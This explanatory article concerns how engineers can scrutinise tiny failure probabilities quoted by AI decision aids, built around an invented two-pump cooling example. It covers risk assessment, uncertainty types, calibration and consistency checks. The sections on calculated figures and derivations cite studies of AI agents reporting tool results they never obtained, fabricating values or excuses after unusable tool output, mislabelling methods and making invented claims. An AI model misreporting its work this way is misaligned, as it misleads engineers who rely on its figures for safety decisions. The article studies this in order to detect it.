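# Reporting deep uncertainty when AI systems quote tiny failure probabilities

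## What a tiny failure probability says, and the kinds of uncertainty behind it

An AI decision aid is an AI system whose output a person uses in making a decision. Engineers, doctors and regulators can ask such a system how likely something is to fail, and for well-built equipment the answer may be a tiny probability, meaning about one in ten thousand or less, per use or per year. In an invented example, a plant has a backup cooling system with two pumps, either of which can do the whole job. An engineer asks an AI aid how likely the system is to fail when the plant calls on it. The aid finds that each pump fails about once in 1,000 demands, multiplies 1/1,000 by 1/1,000, and answers "one in a million per demand". The multiplication is correct, but testing whether the answer is true would take several million starts, which is impractical.

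US nuclear plants already use AI aids, mostly for more modest tasks. Vendors have offered AI tools to nearly all of the country's 94 reactors this year, and most have accepted, according to an October report in IEEE Spectrum excerpted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). One tool, Atomic Canyon's Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), uses regulatory guides and technical reports to answer plain-language questions and searches the industry's records of operating experience, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). A troubleshooting assistant is in development. Austin's *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (2026), a slide deck from the industry's research institute EPRI, lists decision support among the project's aims and includes a warning that every screenshot shows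 unverified output.

According to the Spectrum report, these assistants answer to humans and stay away from plant operations, and neither news account describes them as quoting failure probabilities. But an engineer might search operating records for a pump's failure history, which is also the data used to estimate a failure probability. A tool similar to these assistants could therefore produce the exchange in the pump example.

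### What the figure means

"One in a million per demand" is the probability that neither pump delivers water when the start signal arrives. An analyst would count a pump that starts properly and seizes an hour later as a separate event. The unit is one demand, a single occasion when the plant needs the system. To get a yearly figure, the engineer multiplies by the number of demands in a year, so two demands a year give two in a million per year, and weekly demands give 52 in a million. For a chatbot, the natural unit would be a query, and a chatbot that goes badly wrong once in a million queries will do so about a thousand times in a billion.

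The aid's answer left out the conditions under which its figure holds. Presumably both pumps must have power and be in working order, and neither can be away for repair. If one pump is in the workshop, the same system fails once in a thousand demands.

A rate this small can still matter when there are many demands. Suppose each demand fails with the same probability p, whatever happened on the others. The chance that one demand goes well is 1 − p, the chance that n demands all go well is (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of at least one failure is

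1 − (1 − p)^n

| Number of demands | p = 1 in 1,000,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

For a single plant that calls on the system a few dozen times in its life, all three columns come to less than one percent, and an analyst could hardly distinguish them using the plant's own record. Across a large fleet, they imply very different outcomes.

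The size of the harm matters in the same way. If a failure would cost $10 billion, a probability of one in a million puts the expected loss at $10,000 per demand, while one in ten thousand puts it at $1 million. A third pump might be worth its price if the expected loss is $1 million but not if it is $10,000. So a hundredfold error in a tiny probability can reverse the decision that the number was meant to support.

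### How nuclear engineers build such numbers

The aid's multiplication is a very small piece of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which breaks an accident into component events, gives each a probability and combines the probabilities. The landmark example is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Reactor operation since then has provided a partial check on such estimates.

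A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works back to its causes. In the pump example, the top event is "no cooling water". An AND gate connects it to the two pump failures, because both pumps have to fail. An AND gate multiplies the probabilities of its causes, provided that the failures are independent. An OR gate is for causes that are each sufficient alone, and it adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small. Suppose both pumps push their water through one shared valve, which sticks once in 100,000 demands. An OR gate now joins the valve, at 10 in a million, to the pair of pumps, at 1 in a million, for a total of 11 in a million. Ten elevenths of the risk comes from a part that the aid never mentioned. A minimal cut set is a set of failures that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. This tree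 has two minimal cut sets, the pair of pumps and the valve.

An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, such as the loss of the main cooling, and branches at each safety system or operator action according to whether it works. If the main cooling fails once in ten years, multiplying that by the aid's figure for the backup gives one in ten million per year for losing both. If operators then fail to restore cooling in time on one occasion in ten, the sequence ends in damage once in a hundred million years. These two steps make the number a hundred times smaller than the aid's figure without any new observations of the pumps. Adding up all the sequences that end in damage gives a total such as the core damage frequency, which a regulator can compare with an acceptance guideline.

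PRA depends on analysts identifying failure modes in advance. Jackson and colleagues think it works well for engineered systems with well-understood components but badly for large language models, which work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. That criticism applies more to the engineer's AI aid than to the pumps. Both can fail, but the one-in-a-million figure describes only the pumps.

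### Randomness and lack of knowledge

The standard terms for uncertainty about a PRA result come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide NUREG-1855. Its current revision, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), begins by distinguishing aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the events themselves, such as whether a pump starts on a given attempt. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, including doubt about how well the PRA model represents the plant. Learning more about the system could reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty.

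The aid's figure describes aleatory uncertainty, which here means how often both pumps would fail by chance if the analysis were right. It doesn't measure how likely the analysis is to be right, and an engineer who reads "one in a million" as a measure of confidence has confused the two. Doubt about the analysis itself is epistemic uncertainty, which the guide divides into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

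**Parameter uncertainty** is uncertainty about the value of an input, such as the 1 in 1,000 for each pump. Somebody estimated that value from records. Drouin and colleagues point out that the events in a risk model are mostly rare, so the data are scarce and the uncertainty can be large. The records also need interpretation, because a maintenance log may list a fault without making clear whether the pump would still have worked. PRA analysts usually express this uncertainty as a probability distribution over the input, which represents their degree of belief in its possible values. Multiplying the inputs also makes small errors larger. If the true rate for both pumps is 3 in 1,000, the system fails 9 times in a million, so a threefold error in the input becomes a ninefold error in the answer.

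**Model uncertainty** arises when several modelling approaches are defensible and none is clearly more correct than the others. In the pump example, a large model uncertainty comes from assuming that the pumps fail independently. They may share a power supply, a manufacturer or a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake on both. If whatever stops one pump always stops the other, the second pump adds no protection and the system fails once in a thousand demands. The true answer probably lies between that and one in a million, a thousandfold range. Shared causes are a serious concern in real plants. Plant risk models have attributed up to 70% or more of core damage frequency to station blackout, the loss of the alternating-current power that much of the equipment needs, according to Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment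 (PRA)*.

Another of the guide's examples fits the two pumps almost exactly. Analysts may be unsure whether a given accident requires one pump or two. If it requires two, either pump's failure loses the cooling, so the AND gate at the top of the tree should be an OR gate, and the failure probability rises from one in a million to about one in 500. No amount of data on pump starts would reveal that mistake, because the pump failure rates were correct.

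Even the phrase "per demand" involves a choice of model. Drouin and colleagues cite a constant probability of failure on each demand as an example of a consensus model, because it is common practice for standby equipment. A consensus model is one that experts accept widely enough to treat the choice as settled. They also describe a model in which standby equipment fails at a constant rate over time. In that model, a pump that has stood idle for a year is more likely to be broken than one tested last week, and a single figure per demand is an average over the test schedule.

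**Completeness uncertainty** concerns risks that the analysis leaves out. Analysts know about some of these gaps. A plant may have no earthquake model, the PRA may skip accidents during shutdown, or there may be no agreed way to represent ageing equipment or a badly run organisation. Other gaps exist because nobody has thought of the failure. In the pump example, the analysis covered only the two pumps and left out everything else, including the shared valve, the start signal, the water supply and a possible flood in the pump room. For a known gap, the guide has analysts extend the model or calculate an upper bound to show that the missing risk is small. Neither method works for unknown gaps, so the guide relies on other protections, such as safety margins.

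Drouin and colleagues concede that a change in a parameter can amount to a subtle change in the model, so one could argue that no precise line separates parameter uncertainty from model uncertainty. They keep the distinction because analysts treat the two differently. The mathematical methods for parameter uncertainty are mature. For model uncertainty, analysts usually pick one model and check whether the result changes under others. Analysts can instead include several models and weight them by credibility, as some large studies of reactor accidents and earthquake hazards have done, but Drouin and colleagues describe this as not typical.

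Other fields also use the words differently. Bensi and colleagues trace the split into model, parameter and completeness uncertainty to Vesely and Rasmuson in the 1980s. They also note that some ecologists class inherent randomness as epistemic uncertainty, arguing that a process only looks random to people who lack information about it. These ecologists have a point, because in practice what counts as aleatory depends partly on how closely the analyst has decided to look. For example, a pump that "randomly" fails to start once in a thousand tries may have a corroded contact that an inspection would have found.

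### Deep uncertainty

Some doubts cannot be given a probability distribution, and a separate literature, which grew out of long-range policy planning, starts from those cases. Its origins are usually traced to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risk, which people can calculate, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, gave the modern definition. Deep uncertainty exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the models that relate the main forces at work, the probability distributions for the key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes.

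The engineer's scheme does not cover the disagreement about value. A plant owner and a town downstream might both accept an estimate of one in a million and still disagree about whether it is low enough. For a failure probability, deep uncertainty means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put in it.

*Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) helps relate deep uncertainty to the nuclear categories. It describes any uncertainty by its location in the model, its level on a scale from full knowledge to total ignorance, and its nature, meaning whether it comes from imperfect knowledge or inherent variability. Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty are roughly locations, while aleatory and epistemic are natures. Deep uncertainty is a level, so in principle it can occur at any of the epistemic locations.

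*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) describes four levels of uncertainty between certainty and total ignorance. At level 1, people see no need to measure their uncertainty, or cannot measure it. At level 2, probabilities describe it well. At level 3, there are a few plausible futures or models, but nobody can assign probabilities to them. Level 4 is deep uncertainty, where there are either a great many plausible models or no known ones, and in the second case people know only that they are missing something.

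A pump's failure rate is at level 2 if there is a decent set of start records. It would become deeply uncertain only if experts could not agree on a distribution for it, perhaps because the pump was a new design. The unknown part of completeness uncertainty is level 4 almost by definition. Shared causes of failure are harder to classify. With two or three rival models and no agreed weights, Marchau and colleagues would put them at level 3, just short of deep uncertainty. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel define deep uncertainty more broadly, including uncertainty about model structure and cases where experts cannot agree on the probabilities. Under either definition, deep uncertainty covers much of model and completeness uncertainty but only occasionally parameter uncertainty.

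People disagree about whether to put a number on it anyway. Marchau and colleagues describe this disagreement in climate research, where many researchers argue that uncertainty about emissions rules out reliable probabilities for future climates. Others answer that if experts decline to give probabilities, people who know less will supply their own. Both arguments apply to the pumps. A figure for unknown failures would be partly invented, but an engineer who gets no figure for them will probably treat them as zero, as the AI aid's answer already implicitly does.

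### Calibration, the machine learning test

In PRA, analysts build a probability up from parts and check whether the parts and the structure are sound. Machine learning researchers usually compare a system's probabilities with what happened, regardless of how the system reached them.

A model is calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. If a weather model gives a 30% chance of rain on 100 days, and it rains on about 30 of them, the model is calibrated at 30%. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A model that gives the long-run average chance of rain every day can be perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

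Expected calibration error summarizes the comparison in one number, and a perfect score is zero. The tester sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability and finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened. The tester then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. Suppose a system makes 100 predictions at 80%, of which 70 come true, and 100 at 10%, of which 10 come true. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.05.

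The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between each prediction's stated probability and its outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Unlike calibration error, the Brier score also rewards a system for telling likely cases from unlikely ones.

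Expected calibration error and the Brier score work well for rain forecasts but much less well for one-in-a-million events. Suppose an AI aid states a failure probability of one in a million for each of 10,000 separate demands, and one of them fails. If the stated rate were right, there would have been only about a 1% chance of any failure, so the true rate is probably a good deal higher. Yet the expected calibration error is about 0.0001, which would look excellent on any ordinary benchmark. The Brier score is no more sensitive. A rival aid that stated one in 10,000 each time, exactly matching the record, would score better by only about 0.00000001.

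## Finding out how the AI system produced its number

Calibration scores can barely test a figure of one in a million, so an engineer judging one has to look at how the AI aid produced it. The same "0.0001%" on the screen can come from different methods. A language model may have written the number as text, which makes it a stated probability. Other software may have read it from the probabilities that the model gives to its own output. Or a program may have calculated it, for example by solving a fault tree that the aid built.

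In the pump example, the aid found a failure rate for each pump and multiplied the rates, so its figure looks like a calculation. But a language model can also write "each pump fails about once in 1,000 demands" without checking any maintenance records, and the engineer can't tell from that sentence alone whether the model checked any.

### A probability written as text

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of digits. Suppose the reply so far reads "The probability that both pumps fail is". The model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The surrounding software picks a token, often the likeliest, and adds it to the text. Say it is "0". The model then runs again on the longer text and "." comes out, followed by "000", "1" and "%", with one run for each. (Models differ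 in how they cut up numbers.)

Nothing in this loop requires a count of pump failures or a multiplication. Training has adjusted the model to continue text in plausible ways, and one in a million is presumably a common figure in documents about redundant safety equipment. The model may also have calculated the number, either in its internal layers or in reasoning text that it wrote first. The output looks the same in both cases. Small slips also matter, because writing "00" instead of "000" makes the probability ten times larger, and omitting the percent sign makes it a hundred times larger.

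Researchers disagree about what such a number reflects. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right. (All three have ties to one company, and their paper promotes a rival kind of model.) Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found more than this inside Gemma 3 27B, a model from their employer Google DeepMind, as it rated its confidence in answers to trivia questions. A signal for confidence formed just after the answer, before the model had to write a rating. When the researchers copied this signal from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the rating dropped, although the question and answer had not changed. The signal also accounted for differences in confidence that token probabilities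 did not explain.

A stated probability can help predict whether an answer is right without being accurate. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small chat models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. These experiments also measure a model's confidence in an answer it has just given, rather than something like the failure rate of a pump. The scales are coarse, too. A typical prompt, printed in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), offers ten classes, and the lowest, "No chance", covers 0 to 10%.

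AI models also tend to state the same few probabilities repeatedly. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. The model used only eight values over the whole dataset, and more than half of the time it wrote exactly 95%. Averaged over four datasets, 92% of its answers fell on the five most common values. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved in much the same way. The study did not look at tiny probabilities, but if the same pattern holds for them, a model may answer "one in a million" for many different systems. An engineer can look for signs of this by asking the model about systems whose failure probabilities should differ, such as one with a single pump and one with four.

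Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, tend to be overconfident. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave mathematics questions to three small reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B) and sampled ten responses to each question. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 50%, and confidence stayed high even on wrong answers. An engineer who asks such a model "how sure are you of that figure?" may therefore well get a high number even if the figure is unreliable. The results don't show that these models set failure probabilities too low, because being too sure of an answer is different from underestimating the chance that a pump will fail.

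When an AI system states a probability, the engineer can ask for the model version, the full prompt, the sampling settings and the complete transcript, including any reasoning text and retrieved documents. If none of these contains a failure rate with a source, the engineer should treat the number as a guess.

### A score read from output probabilities

The model gives every candidate token a probability before the software picks one, and some systems report a score based on those probabilities. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) separates three quantities that are easy to confuse: the probability of the next token, the probability of a complete phrase, and a probability that the model writes in its reply. If the model had a 70% chance of writing "0.0001%", the 70% would be the probability of that wording, not the probability that the figure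 is right.

A developer can get a failure probability from token probabilities by asking the model a yes-or-no question, such as "Will the cooling system fail on the next demand?", and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token. The result measures how strongly the model favours one word. This method is likely to be unreliable for probabilities as small as one in a million. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, took the 100 most likely first tokens from Qwen3.8-27B, added up the probabilities of those that meant yes or no, and rounded the result to two decimals. A "yes" with a probability of one in a million might not be among the 100, and if it were, rounding would turn its probability into zero.

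To see how the system produced its number, an engineer needs a record of the exact question, the candidate tokens with their probabilities, and the formula that turned those probabilities into a score. Engineers often can't get this record. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the services that don't return token probabilities.

Where token probabilities are available, Merdjanovska and colleagues propose using them to refine a stated percentage. Their method ignores which digits the model happened to write and takes an average over all the digits it might have written:

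confidence in % = Σ 10d × P(tens digit is d) + Σ d × P(units digit is d), for d from 0 to 9

If a model writes 95 but had a 20% chance of starting with 8 instead of 9, weighting each possible digit by its probability gives a tens part of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88. If the 5 was certain, the result is 93. For Qwen3-32B, this weighting raised the number of distinct values from at most 12 per dataset to at least 630 and made doubtful answers easier to set aside. Expected calibration error barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234, so the finer numbers were hardly more accurate on average.

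The method would not work for tiny probabilities without changes. It is written for whole percentages, and even a slight chance of a large digit outweighs a small answer. If a model is almost certain of 0% but gives a one-in-10,000 chance to a leading 9, that alone adds 0.009 percentage points to the estimate, or 90 in a million.

Token scores can also fail badly on unusual inputs. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the clinical findings of 2,000 real patients, asked for a diagnosis, and grouped the cases by how common the disease was. Qwen2.5-VL-32B ranked the correct disease first in 41% of the less rare cases, but only 4% of cases where the disease affects fewer than one person in 100,000. The expected calibration error of its stated confidence rose from 0.42 to 0.73.

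The researchers also scored each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens and calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gets 0.5. The AUROC for the token score fell from 0.79 on the less rare diseases to 0.36 on the rarest, where a doctor who used the score to decide which diagnoses to trust would have favoured the wrong ones. Stated confidence was much too high, but it still ranked the same model's answers on the rarest diseases well, with an AUROC of about 0.9.

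This is evidence about rare inputs, which are a different problem from tiny probabilities. The diseases were rare, but the probability that the model's first diagnosis was right was about 4% in the worst group, and a few hundred cases are enough to measure that. Backup pumps are ordinary equipment whose failure probability is too small to check. A pump of a completely new design would have both problems.

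### A calculated figure

A calculated figure gives the engineer the most to inspect. It follows from a model and its inputs. For a fault tree, it is the probability of the top event.

According to *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025), it is standard to treat the basic events, the individual failures at the bottom of the tree, as independent because the gates are meant to represent any dependence. An AI system that multiplies the probabilities of these events is therefore following the usual convention. If its tree leaves out a shared cause, the engineer can find the omission by reading the list of basic events.

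The engineer can ask for the tree, the inputs with their sources, the code, and a log of what ran, then rerun the calculation. The log matters because models sometimes describe calculations that never took place. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) documents chatbots presenting invented "output" from code they had not run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 AI agents, built on older models such as GPT-4o, with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, the agents reported tool results without executing any call in 0 to 42.5% of runs. Much of this happened because the software around the model accepted a tool request and a final answer in the same message, then never ran the tool.

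Stronger models seem less likely to invent a calculation outright. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested models on 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science, mainly by having them write and run code. They confirmed ten invented calculations, all from smaller models.

A tool can also run and return something useless. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi, 2026) tested models on 1,024 constructed cases where this happened. When the tool's reply had the status "error", none of the models' responses were dishonest. When the status was "ok" but the value was stale, cut off or otherwise unusable, the share of dishonest responses reached 45.3%. In those responses, the model either asserted a value that the data could not support or made up a reason for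 declining. For the pumps, the same risk would arise if a maintenance database returned half a table without a warning.

A wrong request also makes a wrong final answer more likely. When Gurram replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as another city, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52% to 75%. Fetching the records of a different pump model would be the same kind of error, and only a log with the exact request would reveal it.

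A calculation may not match its description, even when its data are good. One problem from Ran and colleagues required a named set of coefficients for how a gas plume spreads. Strong models, including GPT-5.5, used a different set and labelled it as the required one.

The AI system may also have used a method that doesn't fit the case. The same researchers changed single conditions in their problems so that the usual formula no longer applied. Among problems that a model could solve in their original form, the weakest of nine configurations failed 36% of the altered versions and the strongest failed 3%. The hardest changes pushed a standard approximation outside its valid range, and the nine configurations together got only 42% of those problems right. Multiplying two failure rates is a standard formula of this sort, and it isn't valid for the pumps because they share a power supply.

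### Training models to state better probabilities

Developers can train a model on its own stated confidence by penalizing it with a version of the Brier score. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have the model choose among 101 confidence tokens, from 0 to 100%, after each answer. If qᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is

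Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

They prove that the average penalty is smallest when the model puts all its weight on the token nearest to its true chance of being right. Across five sets of questions, training cut the average expected calibration error from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B. For a true probability of one in a million, however, the nearest token is 0%, so a model that had learned this perfectly would state that the cooling system cannot fail.

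Newer work uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. One method, RLCR, sets the reward to z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer lowers the reward by 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. Wang and colleagues point out that a model learns only from the confidence values it generates, and it hardly ever generates low ones. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, while its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

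Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage beforehand with examples spread evenly over the confidence values. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that answer's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. CalibSFT reduced calibration error with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. The smallest target above zero is 1%, for a wrong answer to a question that the model got right once in 50 attempts.

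Neither ConfTuner nor CalibSFT, in its standard form, trains a model on values between 0 and 1%. Their tests use trivia, mathematics and reasoning questions, where such values seldom matter. Models trained with them may well give better everyday probabilities, but the results are no evidence of improvement on tiny ones.

### Checking the number by asking again

An engineer can test a number from any of these origins by asking for it in several ways. Each question should go into a fresh session, so that the aid can't copy its earlier answer. In the pump example, these answers would all fit the quoted figure:

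| Question | Answer that fits one in a million per demand |
|---|---|
| How many failures would you expect in 10 million demands? | 10 |
| How likely is at least one failure in a million demands? | 63% |
| How likely is a failure within a year of weekly demands? | 52 in a million |
| How likely is it that cooling water arrives on a given demand? | 99.9999% |
| If one pump has failed, how likely is the other to fail? | 1 in 1,000, if each pump alone fails once in 1,000 demands |

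**The derivation** should come before any of these and name every input, its source and each step. For the pumps, it would show that the aid multiplied and that its list of parts has no shared valve. An explanation written afterwards is still generated text, so a sensible derivation doesn't prove that the aid used it. For example, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 gave accurate tables alongside three invented claims about the experiment behind them, all in the same confident tone, though this is a single anecdote. The engineer can instead open the cited records, redo the calculation and rely on that result.

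**Repeating the question** shows how much chance affects the answer. If a few sessions give figures ranging from one in ten million to one in 100,000, the quoted number is accurate to within a factor of ten at best. The engineer should compare the answers in powers of ten, because on an ordinary scale they all round to zero and seem to agree. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which GPT-4's repeated judgements varied most for middling probabilities and less for those near 0 or 1. The answers may also agree closely only because the system habitually gives the same figure, as with the 95% in the film reviews.

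Asking the AI system to restate its probability in a different unit catches slips with zeros and percent signs. It can also turn a tiny probability into an ordinary one. For example, a 5% chance of at least one failure in a million demands implies a rate of about one failure in 20 million demands. If the system first quoted a very different rate, at least one of its figures is wrong. A capable model can do the conversion by formula, so a match may show only that its arithmetic is sound.

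**Changing the wording** matters most when the engineer asks for advice as well as a number. In tests of seven models, *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that switching between gain and loss wording changed the category of the recommendation in 34% of cases, although the probabilities were the same. Giving both the chance of success and the chance of failure cut this to 7%, so an engineer who asks whether to buy a third pump should supply both. Even if the advice stays the same under both wordings, the probability it rests on may still be wrong.

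The probability that a system fails and the probability that it works should add up to 1. Li, He and Li checked this kind of consistency on 480 pairs of questions, each asking whether a label applied and whether it did not. Qwen3.8-27B's sums were off by 0.12 on average when it wrote out its probabilities, and by 0.29 when the researchers read them from the first token. In 196 of the pairs, the first-token scores favored "no" for both a statement and its negation. More recent tests have had better results. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found that seven current models almost always passed simple checks like this one.

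When a failure probability is tiny, the engineer should subtract the success figure from 1 and compare the result with the failure figure as a ratio. Checking only whether the two figures add up to 1 can hide a large disagreement. If the aid puts failure at 0.0001% and success at 99.99%, the total misses 1 by only about 0.0001, but the success figure implies that the system fails once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as the failure figure implies. An aid that calculates one figure by subtracting the other from 1 will pass the ratio check, however wrong the original figure is.

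**Parts and wholes** make the most demanding check. Suppose a maintenance crew might have made the same mistake on both pumps. The law of total probability requires the overall failure probability to equal the sum over both cases, mistake and no mistake, of the chance of the case times the chance of failure in it. In separate sessions, the aid might put the chance of a shared mistake at one in 10,000, the chance that both pumps fail after one at one in two, and the chance that both fail otherwise at one in a million. The parts then give

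1/10,000 × 1/2 + 9,999/10,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 51 in a million

which is 51 times the aid's direct answer.

Potash ran this kind of test with hidden causes that the models had to infer from records, such as an inspection log. For the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed from the one implied by the parts by less than 2 percentage points on average. Other models had larger gaps. GLM 5.3's gaps mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would shrink them, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's largely persisted across wordings.

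In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. Direct answers were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth when the gap was large as when it was small, so a large gap is a useful warning even when the right answer is unknown. But Potash kept the true probabilities between 10% and 90% and counted any answer below 1% as 1%, so nobody knows yet whether the warning works for tiny probabilities.

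A rougher version of the check tests only whether the probabilities are in the right order. Both pumps failing can't be likelier than one pump failing, and a pump's estimated reliability shouldn't rise because the plant tests it less often. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models on both types of rule. The models rated a combined event as likelier than one of its parts in at most 10% of cases, but when a probability should have risen or fallen steadily with the dose of something, they reversed the order in 28 to 33% of cases.

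An aid can pass all of these checks and still be wrong, because they test only whether its answers are consistent with each other. For example, an aid will match every row of the table if it gives the second pump a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing whether or not the first has failed. But if one fault can stop both pumps, its figure of one in a million for both failing may be hundreds of times too low.

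## Working out how small a probability the test data can support

The most direct evidence from outside the aid is a test of the whole cooling system. Suppose the plant's operators have triggered the start signal in 500 such tests and confirmed each time that water arrived. That record is consistent with a failure probability of one in a million, but also with one in 1,000, because a system with a one in 1,000 chance of failure would pass all 500 tests about 61% of the time.

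### The zero-failure bound

For independent tests with a constant failure probability p, the chance of n passes in a row is again (1 − p)^n. By convention, analysts reject any value of p that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. For 500 tests the limit is 0.597%, so the record supports a claim of "below about 0.6%" but no stronger one. The aid's figure is about 6,000 times smaller. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the plant would need about 3 million tests without a failure. At one test every ten minutes, day and night, the tests would take 57 years, and the pumps would presumably wear out long before then.

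Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that classical 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, which would require a prior to calculate.

A good system can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, 3 million tests will produce at least one failure 95% of the time. After one failure, the plant needs about 4.7 million tests in total to support the same limit. For a 90% chance of no failures in 3 million tests, the true rate would have to be about one in 28 million.

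### How the prior decides the answer

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before the tests, and updates it to a posterior. For a failure probability, the convenient choice is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. Each failure adds 1 to a and each pass adds 1 to b. After n passes and no failures, the posterior mean is therefore

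a / (a + b + n)

A uniform prior (a = b = 1) treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = 1/2) is another standard choice for someone who claims to know little. It puts more weight near 0 and 1. The prior in the third row below is for someone who already believes the aid.

| Prior | Mean before testing | Mean after 500 passes | 95% upper limit after 500 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
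| Uniform | 50% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 0.1% | 0.38% |
| a = 1, b = 999,999 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 3 in a million |

From the same tests, two priors that both pass for neutral give estimates that differ by a factor of two, and the believer's prior gives one more than a thousand times lower. In the third row, the 500 passes moved the mean by only 0.05%. So if an AI aid reports a Bayesian estimate of one in a million from a few hundred tests, nearly all of that estimate came from the prior, and the engineer should ask to see the prior. Zhao and colleagues think that assessors often pick a distribution for mathematical convenience, which adds assumptions that nobody has justified. This may do no harm when the data include plenty of failures, but when there are none, the conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions.

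### The case against proving ultra-high reliability by testing

Two papers from 1993 made the classic argument that some reliability requirements are too strict for any test to confirm. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a typical requirement for flight control, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it runs for 10 billion hours between failures on average, so testing one copy until it first fails would take an expected 1.14 million years. Testing ten copies at once, about as many as budgets allow, would cut this to 114,000 years, and a single failure would still be weak evidence of the failure rate.

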